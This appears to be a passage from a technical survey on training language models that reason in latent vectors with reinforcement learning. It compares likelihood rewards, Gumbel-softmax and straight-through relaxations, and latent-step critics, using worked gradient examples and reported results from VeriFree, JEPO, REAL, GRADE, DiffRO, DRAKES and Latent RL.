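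ReLAT samples nothing during these updates, but its reward measures whether the question can be recovered from the latent vectors, not whether the answer is right. Vectors that only copied the question would score well. Yuan and colleagues still report 73.3% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for a method that passes latent states forward without this check, a difference of five questions. The adapted model generates its final answer from the question alone, so the gain comes from the updated weights. The experiment doesn't test whether the soft tokens would be useful as reasoning.

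### Likelihood rewards after written reasoning

Most recent work on likelihood rewards uses ordinary written reasoning, so the model still samples its chain of thought. VeriFree (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*) uses the probability of the reference answer as its reward. JEPO (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*) uses the log-probability. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. It then subtracts the same average computed without any reasoning and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

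| Method | Reward | Does the model sample its reasoning? | Does the update include the reward's own derivative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Log-probability of the reference text | No | Yes |
| ReLAT | Log-probability of the question | No | Yes |
| VeriFree | Probability of the reference answer | Yes | Yes |
| JEPO | Log-probability of the reference answer | Yes | Yes |
| RLPR | Average token probability of the reference answer, adjusted | Yes | No |
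| REAL | Accuracy of the average predicted score, plus a log-probability | Yes | Yes |

Write $c$ for the sampled chain of thought. VeriFree's gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, c)\big]$$

The first term is the score-function estimator for the reasoning, and the second is ordinary backpropagation for the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that this estimate never has higher variance than one that also samples the answer, if only one answer string is correct. Tang and colleagues prove the same when each chain's baseline is the average reward of the others.

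Exact summation helps more when the answer is still uncertain after the reasoning. For a given chain, a sampled 0-or-1 reward has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. This variance is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A chain of thought that ends by stating the answer therefore leaves little variance to remove. In a hybrid model with deterministic latent steps, all the randomness for a given prompt is in the answer, so exact summation removes all of that randomness.

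In the main experiments, Qwen3 8B scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after training with VeriFree, and 65.9% after training with a separate model that checked answers. At 1.7 billion parameters, the scores were 46.9% and 47.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute VeriFree's faster learning to lower variance, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause because the other version used a learned checker and added penalties for format and answer length.

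JEPO's gradient has the same two parts, with $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, c)$ in place of the probability. Averaging logarithms over sampled chains changes the objective. If two chains are equally likely, and the right answer has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, its overall probability is 0.5 and the logarithm of that is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. Tang and colleagues reduce this gap by averaging the probabilities of several chains before taking the logarithm. Deterministic latent steps produce only one chain per prompt, so the gap disappears.

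On the MATH problems, JEPO with four chains per question did about as well on the test set as reinforcement learning with an answer checker, although it earned less reward in training. Zhou and colleagues object that a log-probability objective trains the model to give the right answer even after bad reasoning. If a chain ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, the gradient still pushes the model to write "6". VeriFree's answer term is weaker there because the probability of "6" is low. The objection is weaker for latent reasoning because the gradient of the answer can change the latent vectors that led to the wrong answer, which it can't do to a written chain.

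RLPR does not carry over to latent reasoning so easily. Its published gradient multiplies the reward by the log-probability gradient of the whole sampled response and omits the derivative of the reward itself. The reward depends on the sampled reasoning and the reference answer but not on the sampled answer, so the sampled answer's part of the gradient averages to zero and only adds noise. In a model with deterministic latent steps, every response in a group would get the same reward, so all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. VeriFree and JEPO would still work there because their second term sends a gradient into the latent vectors.

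### Scores with an order

*REAL* applies exact summation to language models that grade text. The model first writes a chain of thought $c$, then gives a score as a single digit. The method never samples that digit during training. It computes the average score directly from the probabilities of the ten digits and compares it with the correct score $y^*$:

$$\hat y_\theta(x, c) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\, \pi_\theta(k \mid x, c), \qquad R(\theta, c) = -(\hat y_\theta(x, c) - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, c)$$

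This regression-aware reward accounts for the order of the scores, so a 4 is a better guess than a 1 when the correct score is 5. It also distinguishes chains that lead to the same digit with different degrees of certainty. Its gradient has a score-function term for the sampled chain and a backpropagated term, weighted by $\beta$, for the prediction.

REAL computes the squared error from the model's average prediction, rather than averaging the squared errors of sampled digits. Suppose the correct score is 3 and the model gives a 50% probability each to 1 and 5. The average prediction is 3, so the squared error in the first part of the reward is zero, but any sampled digit would be wrong by 2. The log-probability in the second part discourages this split. A user also has to use the average prediction at test time, because that is what REAL optimised.

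With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, REAL's scores had an average correlation of 0.679 with the correct scores across four benchmarks. The supervised model it started from reached 0.632, and ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the exact digit reached 0.641. Using the squared error of the most probable digit as a fixed reward gave 0.634, so accounting for the order of the digits was not enough by itself.

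Most of the improvement seems to come from giving each sampled chain a more informative reward. Without the backpropagated term, the correlation was still 0.673. Weighting that term by 1, as the exact gradient requires, gave a lower correlation of 0.667 but a lower prediction error. This ablation provides little evidence about deterministic latent reasoning, which samples no chain, so the backpropagated term would be the whole gradient.

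### When listing answers stops working

The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion two-token sequences. Using a reference answer avoids listing them, but the probability of a long reference can be tiny. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.00003. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* notes that VeriFree's reward produces no learning when the probability is almost zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes log-probabilities as generally more practical for long references.

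VeriFree's training data included only answers shorter than seven tokens. RLPR's average token probability avoids this limit, and replacing it with the probability of the whole sequence lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. But the average does not equal the expected exact-match reward, and it can stay high when the model gets an important token wrong. Suppose a five-token reference contains one decisive digit, and the model gives the other four tokens a probability of 0.95 each. Raising the digit's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 raises the average only from 0.77 to 0.95, while the probability of the whole sequence rises from 0.04 to 0.77.

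When a question has several correct phrasings, training on only one of them can discourage the others. Suppose the model answers the pens question with "8" half the time and "£8" 30% of the time. A checker should accept both, which makes the expected reward 0.8. Raising the model's score (logit) for "£8" increases this expected reward, with a derivative of +0.06. But if "8" is the only reference, the same change lowers the probability of the reference, with a derivative of −0.15. *AutoVerifier* (2026) also argues that exact matching is insufficient as models give longer and more varied responses.

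The remedy is to sum over all equivalent answers, but Tang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and requires working backwards from the checker to every string it accepts. Zhou and colleagues tried a partial version by sampling answers from another trained model and adding those that passed a checker to each question's references. This improved VeriFree only slightly on four mathematics benchmarks, so a single reference may be adequate when answers are short and fairly standard.

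Unit tests can score any program but don't list the programs that pass. One could use the likelihood of a reference program instead, but an equally good program might share few of its tokens. Tang and colleagues worked only on mathematics problems with a ground-truth answer, not on code tasks scored by unit tests. Even with a reference answer, likelihood can be a poor guide to quality. On long mathematical proofs, JEPO beat supervised training at predicting the reference proofs, but the model's own proofs could still have been invalid.

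Human judgement usually comes without a reference, and people can rate only a small sample of the possible responses. Exact summation is still possible if the model chooses among a few fixed replies and someone rates each one. REAL avoids this problem by treating existing ratings as targets to predict, so the error of every digit is known in advance.

If the model can call tools, the trainer would have to sum over the possible calls and run the tool for each one. This is feasible when the model only chooses between using a calculator on a fixed expression and answering directly, since the trainer can run both branches. Ten such choices in a row would require up to 1,024 branches, and a call written as free text has far too many versions to list. The trainer could still compute the probability of a reference answer after the tool's output, but the call would still have to be sampled and would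 need the score-function estimator.

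## Replacing the answer tokens with a continuous approximation

When there are too many answers to list, a trainer can give a neural reward model a continuous approximation of the sampled text. The reward's derivative can then pass through the approximation to the latent steps, whereas sampled tokens would block it. This gives a pathwise gradient of the reward for the approximation, but that reward can differ from the reward for real text.

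### Gumbel-max and Gumbel-softmax

The usual stand-in is the Gumbel mixture that SofT-GRPO uses for its soft tokens, applied here to the answer. Write $\ell_i$ for the model's score (logit) for token $i$ and $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ for its Gumbel noise, where $u_i$ is a uniform draw between 0 and 1. Choosing the token with the highest noisy score, known as the Gumbel-max trick, samples exactly from the model's probabilities:

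$$y = \arg\max_i\, (\ell_i + g_i)$$

This choice has the usual problem of a derivative that is zero for almost every draw.

Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\exp((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

Unlike in SofT-GRPO, the trainer here holds the noise fixed and differentiates through the mixture.

In the two-answer example, "8" has probability 0.2 and "6" has 0.8, so their log-probabilities are −1.61 and −0.22. If the noise is 1.5 for "8" and −0.3 for "6", the noisy scores are −0.11 and −0.52, and Gumbel-max picks "8". The relaxed answer puts 60% of its weight on "8" at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.1 and 51% at 10.

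Low temperatures $\tau$ keep each mixture close to a single real token but make the gradient noisy. Suppose the reward for a mixture equals $\tilde y$, its share of "8". The gradient with respect to the latent number $z$ is then $\tilde y(1-\tilde y)/\tau$, and the true gradient is 0.16.

| Estimator | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.138 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.160 | 0.24 |
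| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.160 | 2.6 |
| Score function, baseline 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.058 |

At a temperature of 0.01, most draws give values near zero and a few give values as high as 25. Relaxation therefore has lower variance than the score-function estimator only when the temperature is high enough, and high temperatures introduce bias.

### Real tokens forward, soft derivatives backward

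The model also receives its own answer tokens as input when it writes the next ones. If they are blurred mixtures, both the model and the reward model receive input unlike any real text. The straight-through estimator, which the chess model's Gumbel variant used for its thoughts, avoids this by using the real token in the forward pass and the soft one only for derivatives:

$$y_{\mathrm{ST}} = y_{\mathrm{hard}} + \tilde y - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y)$$

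Here $y_{\mathrm{hard}}$ is a vector with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the software treats its argument as a constant when computing gradients. The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so the reward model scores ordinary text. In the backward pass, only $\tilde y$ has a derivative. Some versions replace $\tilde y$ with the softmax probabilities, without any noise.

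The straight-through gradient combines the reward's slope at the real token with the sensitivity of a soft token that the reward model never received, so it is not the derivative of anything the model computes.

### From the reward back to the latent vectors

For an answer of one token, the reward model receives the embedding $\tilde e = E^{\top} \tilde y$, where each row of $E$ is its embedding of one token. The chain rule then gives

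$$\nabla_z R = \Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{1}{\tau}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\tilde y) - \tilde y \tilde y^{\top}\big)\, E\, \nabla_{\tilde e} R$$

The rightmost factor is the gradient of the reward with respect to the embedding, computed by backpropagation through the reward model. Multiplying it by $E$ estimates how the reward would change if the answer contained a little more of each token. The softmax derivative converts these estimates into gradients with respect to the logits, and the leftmost factor carries those gradients to the latent vectors. The gradient then passes back through earlier latent steps just as it does with the mixed estimator.

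With the mixed estimator, one sample shows only whether its answer scored above or below the baseline. The relaxed gradient also contains an estimate for every token in the mixture, including tokens the model didn't pick. This can make the gradient less noisy if the estimates are accurate.

In a longer answer, each relaxed token is fed back into the model and influences the next logits. Gradients can therefore pass through earlier answer tokens, which ordinary sampling prevents. But backpropagation must go through the whole answer one token at a time, as well as through the latent chain. The length of the answer is still a discrete choice, so the gradient doesn't capture the effect of stopping one token earlier.

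### What the reward model must accept

The reward model has to be differentiable in its input embeddings, as neural reward models usually are. However, these models are trained only on real tokens, not to score mixtures of them. With the straight-through estimator, the reward model scores a real embedding, but the gradient passes through a mixed one. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* calls the distance between these embeddings the approximation error. Its method feeds the reward model a blend of both embeddings, with a weight that adapts at each position.

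The language model and the reward model also have to use the same vocabulary. If the language model splits "£8" into two tokens and the reward model uses one, a mixture at one position has no counterpart in the other model. The simplest solution is to build both from the same base model.

Memory is the other constraint, because a 64-token answer over a vocabulary of 32,000 has about two million token probabilities, and the software must also store both models' intermediate results for the backward pass. In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) kept only the 256 most probable tokens at each position, which reduces the number of probabilities to about 16,000 but gives no gradient for the tokens left out.

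Exact-match checkers and unit tests can score the text from the forward pass but give the backward pass no useful derivative. A mixture of two programs is not a program, so unit tests cannot run it. One could define a smooth score for mixtures, such as the correct token's share of the mixture. For a one-token answer, applying that score directly to the softmax probabilities gives the exact expected reward from the previous section, without noise or relaxation.

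### Rewards between real answers

Even with a differentiable reward, the gradient of the continuous approximation depends on the reward's values between real answers. Let $s$ be the share of "8" in a mixture of "8" and "6", and suppose the reward model scores the mixture as $s$, $s^2$ or $s^3$. All three give 1 to "8" and 0 to "6", so the expected reward over real answers is the same for each, with a gradient in $z$ of 0.16.

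When the straight-through estimator uses the plain softmax probability in the backward pass, each sample's gradient estimate is the derivative of that probability, 0.16, times the reward's slope at the sampled answer. For $s^2$, the slope is 2 at "8" and 0 at "6". Since the model samples "8" 20% of the time, the average estimate is $0.2 \times 2 \times 0.16 = 0.064$. The table also shows the fully relaxed version and ReinMax, a refinement explained below.

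| Reward for a mixture | Slope at "6" | Slope at "8" | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax, $\tau = 1$ | ReinMax | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| $s^2$ | 0 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| $s^3$ | 0 | 3 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| $2s^2 - s$ | −1 | 3 | −0.032 | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The last reward also gives 1 to "8" and 0 to "6", but it falls below zero when a little "8" is mixed into "6", as might happen if a reward model gave lower scores to unfamiliar input. Its straight-through gradient therefore has the wrong sign, and training with it would make the right answer less likely. The score-function estimator averages 0.16 in every row because it uses only the scores of real answers.

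Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, acknowledge this ambiguity and treat the choice of interpolation as part of the problem the user specifies. A trained reward model's interpolation, however, is a by-product of training on real text. Two such models could agree on the reward for every possible answer and still produce different gradients for the latent steps.

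Lowering the temperature helps the fully relaxed version, whose average approaches 0.16 for all four rewards, though its variance grows. It doesn't fully correct the straight-through version that uses Gumbel-softmax in the backward pass, because that version's average approaches 0.24 for $s^3$.

### Less bias or less variance

Plain straight-through estimation is unbiased when the reward is linear in the mixture, as in the first row of the table. It predicts the change in reward from "6" to "8" using the slope at the sampled answer alone. ReinMax (2023) in effect averages the slopes at both answers, so it is also unbiased for quadratic rewards, but not for $s^3$. *GradInf* (2026) also traces the straight-through bias to a single approximate step in an otherwise exact derivation.

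This accuracy comes with higher variance. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) reports a gradient standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for plain straight-through in a small image model with discrete internal codes. Wang and Bui reduced the variance by averaging part of the ReinMax estimate over several Gumbel draws, but this made the estimate about three times slower to compute and added some bias.

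Wang and Bui's results suggest that bias was a larger problem than variance. With eight codes of 64 categories each, the loss on test images was 115.5 for plain straight-through, 103.4 for ReinMax and 102.8 for the lower-variance version. They conclude that low variance matters more as the number of categories grows. That would favour biased estimators for language, but 64 categories is far fewer than the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary. In the image model, the network that supplied the gradients was also trained alongside the codes, whereas a reward model normally stays fixed.

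Other comparisons give a different ranking. ReDGE, an estimator from Gourevitch and colleagues, turns random noise into a token through a few smooth denoising steps and reduces to straight-through when there is only one step. A model that solved about 1% of Sudoku puzzles unaided solved 89% when guided with ReDGE. The best earlier estimators reached the mid-80s, and plain straight-through did much worse. ReinMax was unbiased on this task because the penalty for breaking Sudoku's rules was quadratic, but it still did worse than ReDGE. In matching images to a text prompt, plain straight-through did about as well as ReDGE, and ReinMax did far worse.

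The relaxation can also be used to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate without biasing it. REBAR, a 2017 method that Wang and Bui describe, starts from the score-function estimate, subtracts a similar estimate computed on a relaxed sample, and adds back an estimate of the subtracted term's average. If the reward model scores mixtures badly, the correction removes less noise, but the gradient estimate is still correct on average. Each sample requires three reward evaluations, two of them on mixtures.

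### GRADE: steering the sentiment of film reviews

Nel tested relaxed answer tokens on a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model received the opening of a film review and continued it for up to 64 tokens, earning a higher reward for more positive text. The reward model had the same architecture and vocabulary as the language model, and Nel trained its scoring layer on 5,000 separate reviews. Nel trained the language model with each method for 250 steps, using the same learning rate and penalty for drifting from the original model.

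| Method | Test reward | Spread of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.510 ± 0.313 | not reported |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 0.617 ± 0.378 | 0.050 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 ± 0.393 | 68.44 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 0.763 ± 0.344 | 0.003 |

The straight-through version clearly earned the highest reward in this experiment. The figures after ± are probably the spread across test reviews. If so, with 25,000 reviews, the averages are precise to a few thousandths. The larger uncertainty is how much the results would change if Nel trained each model again, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Its significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't measure that variation.

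The baselines may also have been weak. REINFORCE stayed close to the original model while the straight-through version moved far from it, so a higher learning rate for REINFORCE might have closed some of the gap. REINFORCE also took about half as long to run, and the comparison doesn't include GRPO. The test reward comes from the same kind of classifier the models were trained to score well on, and there are no human ratings to confirm that the reviews improved.

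Nel attributes the result to low gradient variance. The last column of the paper's results is labelled "variance", but Nel describes the same figures in the text as standard deviations. Low variance isn't enough to show that a gradient is good, since a gradient that was always zero would have no variance. Nel didn't measure how closely any of the gradients matched the true one. Nel also states that Gumbel-softmax never has higher variance than REINFORCE, but in the two-answer example, at a temperature of 0.1, the Gumbel-softmax gradient has a variance of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for REINFORCE without a baseline.

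Ordinary Gumbel-softmax may have performed poorly because its high temperature kept the soft tokens heavily blurred throughout the run. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps but stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.8.

GRADE is evidence that a straight-through gradient can steer short text towards a smooth, sentiment-like reward. It provides little evidence about mathematics or code, where one wrong token can change the reward completely and the scorer often has no derivative. The model also had no latent steps, so the experiment didn't test whether this gradient improves latent reasoning.

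### Speech tokens

Speech synthesis suits this approach better. A language model converts text into discrete speech tokens, and two further networks turn those into sound. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, trained a reward model to recover the text directly from the speech tokens. Their method, DiffRO, relaxes the tokens with Gumbel-softmax and maximises the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the intended text. The reward model is built to take the same tokens that the language model produces, and the log-probability is a smooth reward.

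DiffRO lowered the word error rate of CosyVoice 2, an open speech model, from 1.56% to 0.78% in Mandarin and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. On a fine-tuned version of the model, DiffRO lowered the English error rate from 4.26% to 2.57%, while Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, lowered it to 3.28%. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) adopted DiffRO for a full speech system.

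The gradient improves only what the reward model receives. When Gao and colleagues deliberately trained a model toward a poor sound quality of 2 on a five-point scale, the score predicted from the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the quality of the finished audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77 because the later networks cleaned up the noise.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, compared DiffRO with GRPO using rewards for recognisable speech. DiffRO reduced the Mandarin error rate from 4.28% to 3.42%, while GRPO reduced it to 3.71%, though DiffRO lost slightly more of the speaker's likeness. GRPO deteriorated after about 1,500 steps, but DiffRO remained stable. This is more direct evidence than GRADE's for preferring relaxation to the score-function approach, but it again comes from a reward model made for the task.

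Adding the DiffRO and GRPO losses raised the English error rate slightly above its level before training. Some sampled responses repeated themselves and never stopped, and the differentiable reward gave harmful gradients on them. Applying DiffRO only to responses that scored above average under GRPO fixed this, and error rates fell to 3.38% in Mandarin and 5.40% in English, lower than with either method alone. This combination used the score-function method to select which responses to reinforce and the reward's derivative to guide how to improve them.

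### DNA and proteins

An earlier method, DRAKES, backpropagates through a chain of relaxed choices, much as a hybrid model would. Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024) applied it to masked diffusion models of DNA and protein sequences in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*. It replaces the random choice at each unmasking step with Gumbel-softmax and differentiates a learned reward back through the steps. In practice, they cut off the gradient partway because backpropagating through only the later steps often worked better.

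In the protein task, the model had to design sequences that were stable and folded into a given shape. DRAKES raised the share that met both criteria from 34.4% to 78.6%, averaged over three training runs, while the best competing method reached 63.6%. These results are computer predictions, and Wang and colleagues left laboratory tests to future work. The relaxed gradient worked in this task, but the main experiments didn't compare it with the score-function estimator.

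Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, a separate predictor classified every sequence as stable, but only 34.1% folded correctly. A gradient that follows the reward model this closely can reinforce that model's errors, a risk that *RRPO* (2025) also raises for DiffRO.

The relaxation can misdirect training even when the reward formula is correct. *MDNS* (2025) applied DRAKES to a small physics model with a known target distribution. At temperatures of 1 and 0.1, the reward rose during training, but the model never learned to sample from the target distribution. The paper attributes this failure to the Gumbel-softmax approximation. Later work on discrete diffusion has partly returned to estimators that need only the reward's value. *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lists one such method and notes that DRAKES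 requires a differentiable reward.

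## Scoring the latent steps directly

Even when the answer is relaxed, the gradient still has to pass through it to get from the reward to the latent steps. A trainer can instead remove the answer from the gradient's path by using a critic that predicts the finished answer's reward from the latent vectors. The prediction is a smooth function of those vectors, so the trainer can backpropagate it into the model without sampling an answer first.

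### From latent vectors to a predicted reward

For the pens question, the model computes its six latent vectors $z$, and the critic, with weights $\phi$, maps them to a score $V_\phi(x, z)$. The trainer then changes the model's weights to raise that score:

$$\nabla_\theta V_\phi(x, z(\theta)) = \Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_z V_\phi(x, z)$$

The trainer holds $\phi$ fixed during this step. Otherwise, as Özeren and Assenmacher point out, the critic could learn to predict high rewards for everything.

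Nothing is sampled between the weights and the score, so this gradient is pathwise. It doesn't require a list of possible answers or a reward model that accepts blurred tokens. Whether it also improves real answers depends on the critic.

### The deterministic policy gradient

Reinforcement learning already uses this method for continuous actions, such as the forces applied by a robot's motors. A deterministic policy $\mu_\theta$ chooses one action $a$ for each state $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the expected total reward after taking that action. The deterministic policy gradient theorem, which *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) attributes to Silver and colleagues (2014), gives the gradient as

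$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s, a)\big|_{a = \mu_\theta(s)}\big]$$

The gradient depends only on how $Q$ changes with the action and how the action changes with the weights, as *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025) notes. In a hybrid model, the prompt is the state and the whole latent chain is the action. The environment is everything after the answer boundary, including the sampling and the scorer.

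*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this formula as the limit of the ordinary policy gradient when the noise added to an action shrinks to zero. The variance of the noise-density estimate grows as the noise shrinks, but the deterministic formula avoids this problem because it uses the slope of $Q$ instead of a single sampled reward. But a deterministic policy doesn't explore, so the critic needs training data from some other policy, such as one with added noise.

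### What a perfect critic leaves untrained

If the critic were perfect, so that $V(x, z) = \mathbb{E}[R(y) \mid x, z]$, its derivative with respect to $z$ would be the exact gradient for the latent steps. In the two-answer example, $V(z) = \sigma(z)$, so its slope is 0.16, the exact gradient found earlier.

But the critic would give no gradient for the answer head. If the head had a bias $c$, so that the probability of "8" was $\sigma(z + c)$, the true gradient for $c$ would also be 0.16. The score $V(z)$ reaches the model's weights only through $z$, so the critic's gradient for $c$ is zero. The full gradient needs both parts:

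$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_y\big[(R(y) - b)\, \partial_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big|_{z\ \text{fixed}}\big] + \Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_z V(x, z)$$

The first part is the score-function estimator with the latent vectors detached. The critic replaces only the gradient that the mixed estimator would backpropagate from the answer's log-probability through those vectors.

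Leaving out the first part can do harm when the same weights produce the vectors and the answer. Suppose $z = 2\theta$ and the model answers "8" with probability $\sigma(z - 3\theta)$, which is 0.5 at $\theta = 0$. With the head held fixed, a larger $z$ makes "8" more likely, so the gradient from even a perfect critic raises $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.1$, the critic's score rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but the actual probability falls to 0.475 because the head has changed too.

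### Where the critic gets its targets

The trainer doesn't know the true value function and has to estimate it from scored text. The model samples an answer from each latent chain, the scorer grades it, and the trainer fits the critic to the result:

$$\min_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(x, z) - R(y))^2\big]$$

With enough data and a flexible critic, the best prediction at each $z$ is the expected reward. The boundary between latent steps and discrete answers is now part of the critic's training. Kang and colleagues describe the same problem for LaDi-RL, where the policy acts on latent vectors but receives a reward only after decoding them into text. If the scorer is neural, its derivative is again not used.

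Another difficulty is that deterministic latent steps produce only one latent chain per prompt. The data therefore contain differences in reward between prompts, but no information about how reward would change if one prompt's latent vectors changed. Two critics could fit every example equally well and still have opposite slopes at every latent vector in the data.

Adding noise to the latent steps while collecting data would make it possible to estimate the slope. However, fitting a straight line to the rewards takes about as many answers as the noise-density estimator needs, nearly 6,000 in the two-answer example, because both use the same comparisons. A critic can need fewer answers only by reusing old data or applying what it learns from one prompt to others.

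### Accurate values and wrong slopes

Even a critic with very accurate predictions can have the wrong slope. Suppose the critic in the two-answer example has learned

$$\hat V(z) = \sigma(z) + 0.01 \sin(50z)$$

The critic's error never exceeds 0.01. Checking a prediction to that precision at a single latent vector would take about 1,600 sampled answers, so ordinary validation would be unlikely to detect this error. But the derivative of the error is $0.5\cos(50z)$, which reaches 0.5, while the true slope is 0.16. Near the starting point, the critic's slope ranges from about −0.34 to 0.66 and has the wrong sign for roughly 40% of values of $z$.

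At the starting point, the critic's slope is 0.65, which happens to have the right sign. If the trainer raises $z$ in small steps, the score stops improving after $z$ has risen by only 0.04, and the probability of "8" stops rising at 0.207. With the true slope, the probability would have kept rising towards 1.

Averaging the slope over noisy copies of the latent vector removes this error. With noise of 0.33, the sine wave cancels almost completely, and about 490 evaluations of the critic give the slope to within 10% without sampling any new answers. Errors that vary slowly with $z$ would not cancel, and the critic's training does not rule them out.

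The theory of deterministic policy gradients recognises this problem. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) restates a result from Silver and colleagues that guarantees an exact gradient under two conditions. The critic must minimise the squared error of its slope, not of its value, and its slope must have the form

$$\nabla_a Q_\omega(s, a)\big|_{a = \mu_\theta(s)} = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)^{\top} \omega$$

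Here $\omega$ has one coefficient per policy weight, so a critic for a model with 1.5 billion weights would need 1.5 billion coefficients.

The slope condition also seems to require knowing the true slope, which a robot's trainer cannot observe. A hybrid model's trainer can estimate it, because the answer head is differentiable. Averaged over sampled answers, $(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_z \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ equals the true slope, so a trainer could fit the critic's slope to these samples. The critic would then pool the mixed estimator's noisy estimates across many answers and prompts. None of the experiments below tests this.

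### A critic on six latent steps

Özeren and Assenmacher tested a latent critic on their Coconut-style version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. They first trained the model on 300,000 school mathematics problems with written solutions, then used Coconut's staged training to replace its reasoning, one sentence at a time, with six latent steps.

They then trained this latent model further in two separate ways. One used GRPO with the loss computed only on text tokens. The other used their new method, Latent RL, which begins by training a critic. The latent model answered 20,000 problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of math questions, and an automatic checker scored the answers. The critic was the model itself with a linear layer on top. Training changed only that layer, which learned to predict from each latent vector whether the answer would be correct.

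In the next phase, they trained the model on another 10,000 problems to raise the critic's predictions at the latent steps. After each update, they retrained the linear layer on the latest scored answers. The loss contained no term for the answer tokens, so the answer head could change only as a side effect of training the shared weights.

The table gives pass@1 and then pass@4 for every model. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems and MATH-500 has 500.

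| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no example in the prompt | 24.8 / 49.7 | 12.1 / 27.4 |
| Original model, one example in the prompt | 57.0 / 73.4 | 25.4 / 40.2 |
| Written reasoning, supervised | 62.6 / 76.0 | 22.0 / 32.0 |
| Written reasoning, then GRPO | 72.6 / 82.5 | 38.7 / 50.0 |
| Latent steps, supervised | 22.6 / 29.9 | 8.5 / 12.4 |
| Latent steps, then GRPO | 21.8 / 24.1 | 9.2 / 14.0 |
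| Latent steps, then Latent RL | 22.7 / 30.1 | 8.4 / 13.2 |

Latent RL had no measurable effect. Its largest change was 0.8 points, and the standard error of each score is about 1 point. GRPO lowered pass@4 on GSM8K by 5.8 points while pass@1 barely changed, which suggests that it made the model's answers less varied without making them more accurate. When asked for the number of divisors of 196, all three latent models gave the same wrong answer, 14.

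The latent model was a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Replacing written reasoning with latent steps had cut GSM8K accuracy by 40 points, and those steps may have contributed little to the answers. The model scored 22.2% with two steps, 22.6% with six and 22.3% with sixteen, but only 2.7% with 64. If the answer hardly depends on the latent vectors, even a perfect critic can provide only small gradients. The supervised stage was also fragile. In an ablation, removing the written reasoning 12 tokens at a time, instead of sentence by sentence, lowered GSM8K accuracy from 17.9% to 7.5%.

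Özeren and Assenmacher give two reasons why GRPO may have failed. The model wrote no intermediate tokens for GRPO to reinforce, and it could not learn to reason for longer because the number of latent steps was fixed. Their experiments suggest two more. The penalty for drifting from the original model had a weight of 0.64 for the latent model and zero for the model that wrote out its reasoning. Correct answers were also rare. On MATH-500, the supervised latent model failed all four attempts on 88% of problems. If the training problems were about as hard, most groups of eight answers contained no correct one for GRPO to compare with the wrong ones.

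### The unstable run and the frozen critic

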